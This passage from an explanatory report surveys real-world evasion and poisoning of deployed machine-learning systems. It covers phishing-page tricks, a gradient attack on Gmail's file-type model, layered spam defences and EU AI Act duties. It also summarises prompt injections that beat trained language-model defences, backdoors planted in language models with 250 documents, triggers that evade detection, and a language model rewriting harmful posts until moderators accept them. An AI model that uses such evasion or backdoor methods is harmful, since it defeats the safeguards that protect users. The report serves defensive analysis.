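The table shows what the researchers found on the 100 pages. The numbers add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tactics.

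| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Partly covered elements | 3 |

None of these tricks requires the attacker to compute a gradient. Phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

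However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A phisher who calculated the changes well could push the score so low that the detector would confidently accept the page, and no analyst would see it. The researchers also picked out the 100 pages by looking at screenshots, so they could easily have missed changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common among partly successful attempts, but it provides little evidence about fully successful ones.

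Apruzzese and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet. They called for forensic methods that could provide proof.

They argue more broadly that a phisher has little reason to do anything harder if blurring a logo works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the main expense is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious common pattern, rather than computing the gradients. If he is right, criminals might start using gradients fairly quickly once someone sold them such a tool.

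Crude evasion can also make a phishing page less likely to fool the person who opens it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran two studies with 470 people in total. One group judged ordinary phishing pages, and the other judged altered ones, including some of the 100 real examples. People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing. Three of the four kinds of alteration that the researchers made themselves fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, but added typos made pages easier to spot. Phishers therefore have some reason to want subtler methods.

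(Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 or so pages as ones the detector had missed. Apruzzese and colleagues reported only that the detector was unsure about them.)

### The 2021 evasion contest

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a contest in which teams had to alter the code of ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, without changing how the pages looked. An evasion counted if a detector gave a page a score below 0.1. Teams could send as many queries as they liked, but if teams had the same number of evasions, the one with fewer queries ranked higher. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

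| Place | Queries | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | expert knowledge of web pages, two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | not published |
| 3 | 608 | expert knowledge, one person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | probably automated |

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on expertise. They also point out that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort, since the winners used about half as many queries as the third-placed team but took much longer. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did.

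The contest is less helpful for judging what criminals would choose. The winners, who worked for Kaspersky, had planned to build a substitute model, but dropped the idea because it would have taken many more queries than the few hundred the leading team had made. Because of the contest's rules, they relied on expertise instead. A phisher who doesn't mind sending 10,000 queries might prefer the fourth team's method, which got the same number of pages through and probably took less human work. However, the contestants saw an exact score for every attempt, which phishers usually don't.

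### Which "real-world" cases were attacks?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined published cases cited as real-world attacks on machine learning. Most came from ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue that lists Tay. After they excluded cases with no other detailed reference and attacks that didn't use algorithms, such as the one on Tay, eight cases remained.

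Three of the seven cases were academic experiments, including one with a patterned hat meant to defeat face recognition. In three others, outsiders found a weakness and told the company. One of these weaknesses was in a malware detector that treated files as harmless if they contained certain strings, much like the "good words" that spammers once used. The seventh was Google's accusation that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, a case that needed no machine learning on either side.

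Only the eighth case was plainly a crime. Fraudsters in China used stolen photos and faked video to get past a government face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues count this case as less relevant because a different identity check could have prevented much of the fraud. That is a fair point about defence, but the fraudsters still got past the face-recognition check.

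The review supports the claim that many well-known examples are demonstrations. It doesn't establish that evasion is rare, because it excludes attacks that people carried out by hand, and those include most simple tricks. Raff and colleagues also put the probability of poisoning close to zero, based on their judgement and on finding no suitable case. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the large poisoning attempts on Gmail's spam filter that Google reported in 2018.

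In ATLAS, MITRE labels a case study an "incident" if someone actually attacked a system, and an "exercise" if researchers or a security team staged the attack. MITRE also rates each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Roughly, these mean that the technique works in research, that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and that real attackers have used it. MITRE added a filter for these ratings to help companies tell emerging threats from mature ones.

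MITRE's ratings can lag behind events. In the July 2026 version, MITRE rates jailbreaking (getting a language model to ignore its restrictions) as realized, but rates poisoning the text that a model retrieves as only demonstrated. It last changed the poisoning entry in May. In June, activists got DuckDuckGo's AI to announce Donald Trump's death, an attack that arguably qualifies as realized.

The label "incident" doesn't indicate how an attacker worked. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of an ATLAS entry with this label, appears to describe the same pages with blurred and cropped logos that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. Its summary refers to "adversarial examples" in a detector's logs. Researchers use that term for inputs designed to fool a model, but many readers will associate it with gradients.

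### What do practitioners report?

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reach a public database. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems. They concluded that all six attacks they studied, including poisoning, backdoors and evasion, were possible in practice. But they found that researchers often assume an attacker can alter more training data, or send more queries, than companies allow.

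This criticism applies to some attacks more than others. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach only 1% of the data, which they say is too little for most published poisoning attacks. Yet 1% was enough to ruin SpamBayes, and 250 documents, far less than 1% of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor in language models. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks need little access and that companies should defend against them.

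In an earlier survey by Grosse and others, practitioners reported cases of both poisoning and evasion. These reports suggest that public databases are incomplete, though practitioners may sometimes have misidentified the cause.

Practitioners don't seem very worried. When Grosse's group asked them about defences against attacks on machine-learning systems, the typical reply, as Apruzzese and colleagues summarise it, was "Why do so?" This could mean that attacks are rare, or that few companies look for them and the rest have nothing to report.

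*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intrusions into computer networks, says there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### A calculated attack on Gmail

In at least one case, a calculated attack may be easier than the alternatives. Hiding malware (malicious software) from a good scanner normally takes a lot of skilled work. Google researchers avoided most of that work by attacking a different part of Gmail's defences (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*).

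Running the most thorough scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages:

1. A quick check looks for signs of known malware.
2. Other software, including a small neural network called Magika, identifies the type of file.
3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type.

If Magika misidentifies a PDF as a program, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

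Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers had white-box access, which critics of this kind of research often call unrealistic. They used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change. In a first test on 1,130 files, which did not require the altered files to still work, changing 5 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them. When the researchers kept the files working, in seven common formats, they had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%.

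The 90% figure is the success rate against Magika, not the share of malware that would have reached people's inboxes. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through the live service to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they also had to get past other checks. Some recipients might have had trouble opening the altered file. The test showed that the whole attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

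The researchers then looked for a way to protect Magika. Keeping Gmail's version secret helped somewhat. Changes of 10 bytes calculated on one substitute model fooled the secret version only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for changes calculated on the exact model. But an attacker who trained many substitutes could make up most of that difference. Training the model on altered files also helped against small changes, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and a stronger form of this training lowered it to below 90%.

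In the defence that Google adopted, software partly scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | the exact model | 512 substitutes, but not the key |
| Bytes changed | 13 | 50 |
| Success rate against Magika | 90% | 20% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the attacker has lost access to the exact model. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the new system could still defeat it. An attacker also has no reason to stop at 50 bytes, since people don't look at a file's bytes and many formats allow changes that don't affect how the file works. Enough random changes could fool even the hardened model, so guessing may still work here too.

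Nasr and colleagues agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that very few cases are known of real attackers using gradients. The attack by Nasr's team depended on a public model that Gmail used unchanged, an advantage that a phisher facing a private detector lacks. Their work and the Content ID experiment show that calculated attacks can succeed against real services, but neither shows that criminals have tried them.

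That could change as defences improve. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against paying for more robust models now, but they expect these attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies fix only their other weaknesses. They think the risk is already high for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses use.

### Do AI agents make guessing cheaper?

The contest suggested that evasion takes a lot of human time and expertise. An AI agent that could study a rejected page, revise it and try again would reduce the need for both.

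In EvoHarmBench, the most relevant evidence from 2026, a language model repeatedly rewrote harmful posts and roughly doubled the share that moderators accepted. It had no gradients and worked by trial and error, much as a human evader would, but without fatigue.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about real attackers. The researchers ran the moderators themselves and had no accounts to lose. On Facebook, the checks for automated activity might have stopped the same campaign early. The experiment also did not measure how many spammers have begun to work this way.

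If agents do make guessing easier, attackers will have even less need for gradients, so evasion could become much more common without resembling most of the attacks researchers study. Agents would probably help most where an attacker can practise in private. For example, anyone could download Magika and test as many altered files as they liked without sending any to Gmail.

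## What protects a deployed system, and what does the protection cost?

Operators can make evasion and poisoning slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but a determined attacker can usually still succeed. Most defences also burden honest users, often by blocking some legitimate content. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that, because anyone with enough resources can eventually succeed, the aim of a defence is to make the attack cost more than it is worth.

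### Fewer answers and fewer tries

An attacker who works by guessing needs to know which guesses succeeded. Bursztein therefore advises operators to give little feedback, delay it, and avoid revealing a classifier's score. The teams in the 2021 phishing contest saw an exact score after every attempt, and the rewriting model in EvoHarmBench received the moderator's reasons. Both would probably have done worse without that feedback.

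Silence also hurts honest users, who can't fix a mistake or write a useful appeal if they don't know what they did wrong. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their content, except when the content is deceptive bulk advertising, which covers much spam.

Operators can also limit how often an account or internet address can query the system. Under a limit of ten queries per account per day, the contest's winners would have needed 32 accounts to make their 320 queries in one day. The fourth-placed team would have needed about 1,000 accounts for its 9,982 queries. Such limits therefore slow automated trial and error more than they slow experts. Bursztein adds that the limits have created a demand for fake accounts and hijacked computers, which criminals sell on black-market forums.

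These measures don't help much if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against antivirus programs before the customer uses it. Limits on repeated tries also make no difference if the first try works, as it usually did when Yang and colleagues hid harmful sentences in product reviews.

### Facebook's four layers

An attacker has a harder task if the operator combines detectors that examine different things. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers:

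1. **Automation.** The system looks for bots and scripts, including those that only read pages.
2. **Access.** Posting requires an account, so the system looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen login credentials.
3. **Activity.** Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach many people. The system examines how an account interacts with others, what it does and how fast.
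4. **Application.** Classifiers judge the content itself, for example to detect nudity or hate speech.

Altering an image until the nudity classifier accepts it gets a spammer past only the last layer of defense. It doesn't make a hijacked account look genuine or its posting pattern look normal.

The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is inconclusive, the system can limit how many posts the account makes. A separate step chooses the response, which might be to remove the post, ban the user, show a puzzle that is hard for software to solve, or hold off for now.

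The first three layers are less useful against real people who post banned material by hand. Many of those who shared the Christchurch video were probably ordinary users with genuine accounts, so Facebook had to recognise the video itself. Apruzzese and colleagues explain why fooling one model isn't enough, but they give no figures for how much each layer stops and don't show how well the whole system works.

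Several content classifiers can also protect each other if they make different mistakes. In the tests by Alecci and colleagues, one colour change got 44% of flagged images past Amazon's service, 8% past OpenAI's and 6% past Google's. If the three services failed independently, the share that got past all of them would be

$$0.440 \times 0.081 \times 0.063 \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2%. But if the images that fooled Google also fooled the other two, the share would be about 6%, no better than Google alone. The researchers didn't test the services in combination, so the true figure could be anywhere up to about 6%.

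Combining services can also produce more false alarms. If each of three services wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent images, a platform that blocks every image any of them flags could block up to 0.3% of innocent images.

### Training on altered examples

Developers can add altered examples to the training data with the correct labels. This works fairly well against changes they expect. For example, retraining restored most of the accuracy that text classifiers had lost to typos.

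Training a model to resist known attacks works much less well against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that its developers had trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time. They say that meaningful robustness has come only from training that keeps generating new attacks as the model changes, and only against the kinds of attack included in that training.

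According to Raff and colleagues, training a model this way can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The hardened model is also usually less accurate on normal inputs. They calculate how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up:

$$z = pA$$

Here $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. When Google hardened Gmail's file-type model, its accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. By this rule, hardening would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks.

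The rule ignores the cost of training and assumes that a successful attack does no more damage than an ordinary error. If an attack costs $k$ times as much, the same reasoning gives

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With $k = 10$, the company in the example could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. Their advice that most companies should not harden their systems therefore depends heavily on how much damage an attack would do.

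### Human review

A detector can pass uncertain cases to a person. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent reviewers about 300 pages a day for the 40 most-imitated websites alone. Few of these pages showed signs of evasion, but the company used them to improve the detector.

Human review can't catch an attack that makes the detector confidently wrong, because no person sees the case. Alecci and colleagues also point out that manual moderation is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that it exposes moderators to harmful material.

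### The price of strictness

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 1,000 are banned material. Its filter catches 95% of the banned uploads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Banned uploads | Innocent uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 50 | 9,989,001 |

The platform blocks about 10,000 innocent uploads to stop 950 banned ones. Only 9% of what it blocks is banned material, even though the filter makes the right decision on 99.9% of uploads. Banned material is so rare that even a tiny error rate on everything else produces far more mistakes than there are banned uploads.

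With a higher threshold, the filter might catch 80% of the banned uploads and wrongly flag 0.01% of the rest. It would then block about 1,000 innocent uploads instead of 10,000, but let through 200 banned ones instead of 50. That trade-off might suit a copyright filter but not a filter for recordings of murders.

The platform could instead keep the lower threshold and have people check everything the filter blocks. Checking the 10,949 blocked uploads at one minute each would take about 182 hours. If the reviewers were wrong 2% of the time, about 200 innocent uploads would stay blocked and 19 banned ones would go online.

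A wrong decision can do serious harm. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse and Google closed his account, so he lost his email, photos and phone number. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

Most wrongful claims on YouTube are less serious but much more common. Uploaders won about 8.6 million disputes over Content ID claims in 2025, though most of these claims probably only diverted advertising money. Looser matching can also produce many false matches, as audio matching did with the Christchurch video.

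Attackers can exploit a strict system by filing false reports about legitimate content. Bursztein advises operators to assess whether reports are genuine, and then combine them with other evidence, before imposing any penalty. This protects innocent users but delays action on harmful content.

### Limiting each user's influence

Against poisoning, operators can limit how much any one user contributes to the training data. Suppose a million honest reports arrive, along with 100 reports from each of 1,000 hostile accounts. With $a$ hostile accounts, $c$ reports per account and $H$ honest reports, the hostile share is

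$$\frac{ac}{H + ac}$$

The table shows the effect of counting at most five reports per account, if no honest user files more than that.

| | Hostile reports | Honest reports | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 9.1% |
| Cap of five | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

To get back to 9.1%, the attacker would need 20,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If the first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, 100 reports from one account count as about 5.2. This has almost the same effect as the cap, but still gives some weight to an honest user's sixth report.

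A hostile share of 0.5% isn't necessarily safe. Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes unusable by controlling 1% of the training messages, although those messages were extremely long. An attacker can also concentrate on one spam campaign. If only 1,000 of the million honest reports are about that campaign, 5,000 hostile reports about it outnumber them five to one. The operator therefore has to check the hostile share within each campaign as well as overall.

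### Trusted sources and suspicious examples

An operator can rely more on labels from its own staff or paid reviewers, which worked better than public feedback for Meta's reward model. But these labels cost money, and a small team may be slower than millions of users to notice a new kind of spam.

Raff and colleagues point to cryptographic signatures for protecting downloaded data, which let a developer check that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. This could stop an attacker who buys an expired web address and substitutes different pictures, but not one who posts a false comment on a page before the publisher signs the collection.

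Developers can also test how each training example affects the model before accepting it, as Nelson and colleagues did with SpamBayes. On 50 test messages, each dictionary-attack email caused an average of at least 6.8 extra mistakes, while each ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4, so the two were easy to separate. The method misses focused attacks, and it requires extra training runs for every email, which is practical for a small spam filter but not for a large language model.

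The other defence kept the poisoned data and adjusted the filter's thresholds to compensate. The filter then never labelled honest mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort most of the spam themselves.

### Checking a new model before it takes over

Before replacing a model, the operator can run the new version on the same live traffic without acting on its decisions. Bursztein recommends comparing the two versions' outputs to see how much has changed.

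Comparing the old and new filters' decisions on the same emails can reveal changes that don't appear in the totals. Suppose each filter blocks 400,000 of a million emails, but the new one accepts 3,000 that the old one blocked and blocks 3,000 others instead. If most of the newly accepted emails advertise the same product, someone may have poisoned the training data. The comparison takes extra computing, and somebody has to review the disagreements, most of which usually have innocent explanations.

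Bursztein also recommends a fixed test set of known attacks and normal content that every new model must handle correctly before release. Users should not be able to influence this set, or it may contain the same fakes as the training data, as probably happened in Kaspersky's experiment. The operator also has to keep adding examples, or the test will cover only old attacks.

Neither check reliably finds a backdoor, because the trigger may not appear in the traffic or the test set.

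### Launching, stopping and restoring a system

Bursztein warns that new products are particularly exposed, because attackers test new features very quickly, when the developer has no past attacks to learn from. Developers can prepare by asking people to attack the system before launch. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case studied. In a smaller comparison, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants succeeded in all of them, partly because there were many participants and only one had to succeed. The researchers recommend telling testers how the defences work, so they can look for specific weaknesses.

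Hostile testing can miss attacks, as Microsoft's stress tests did with Tay. A gradual release limits the damage by giving the system to a small share of users first. But attackers may not be among those users, or may wait until everyone has access.

The operator also needs to be able to stop the system. Bursztein recommends controls that delay or halt processing while engineers investigate, and a rehearsed plan that includes whom to call. An operator who stops a spam filter must either hold up everyone's mail or let the spam through.

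Restoring an earlier model can be quick, as when OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update after three days. After a poisoning attack, however, the operator also has to remove the bad examples, or the next training run will bring the problem back. This requires a record of which data went into each version.

Monitoring for unusual behaviour can catch attacks that nobody predicted. When the price of Bitcoin soared in late 2017, people began mining it on Google's cloud computers using free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Google hadn't expected this, but its monitoring detected it because mining changed how the machines used resources. Bursztein doesn't report how many legitimate customers the system flagged.

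### Which defences hold when attackers adapt?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recently tested 12 published defences for language models, adapting their attacks to each one. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of four detectors meant to catch malicious text missed more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem, though the researchers think detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

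These experiments concern attempts to make language models break their rules or follow someone else's instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about spam or video filters. The researchers also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they let the attack use the detector's score. They tested whether each defence could fail, but didn't measure the resources needed to attack a live service. An operator that hides scores and suspends suspicious accounts might do considerably better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive testing is still limited for AI agents that browse the web.

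Defences against poisoning have similar problems. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups them by whether they work before, during or after training. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious examples, but a well-chosen trigger may not look suspicious. *SCOUT* (2025) describes backdoors that use ordinary medical terms as triggers and so evade methods that look for odd language. The defence it proposes did well in its own tests, but the paper leaves adaptive attackers to future research.

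After training, the operator can look for inputs that activate a backdoor. The method in *Probe before You Talk* (2025) uses a harmful test question that the model should refuse, and checks whether the incoming text changes the response. When the attacker knew the question and designed the backdoor around it, the method scored 42% on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing. The paper calls this scenario unrealistic because an operator could choose from countless questions. That argument is reasonable if the operator keeps the question secret, but not if operators all use the published one.

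Google's hardened file-type model also depends on a secret key, and it resisted most small changes calculated without that key. These two cases suggest that a secret the operator can change offers some protection against adaptive attackers, but they don't show how long that protection would last against someone who keeps querying the live system.

### What does the law require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to both evasion and data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum attack success rate, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

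A separate rule requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that the systems' own biased outputs influence later inputs. It doesn't specifically mention hostile users.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national supervision weren't ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the old and new dates:

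| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules will generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Spam filters, copyright filters and entertainment chatbots don't normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 probably wouldn't cover Gmail's filter, Content ID or a new Tay.

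Article 55 of the same law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both articles.

It is also unclear what evidence will satisfy regulators. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists reports of robustness tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions" as one way to demonstrate compliance. A test with blurry images might fit that description even if nobody tried to fool the system.

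A narrower duty took effect on 2 December 2026, when the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that could foreseeably produce such material but lack adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's explanatory text, the safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Providers are also expected to respond when they learn that people have bypassed them. A provider whose filter fails against a simple, well-known disguise could therefore be breaking the law, but only for these kinds of content.
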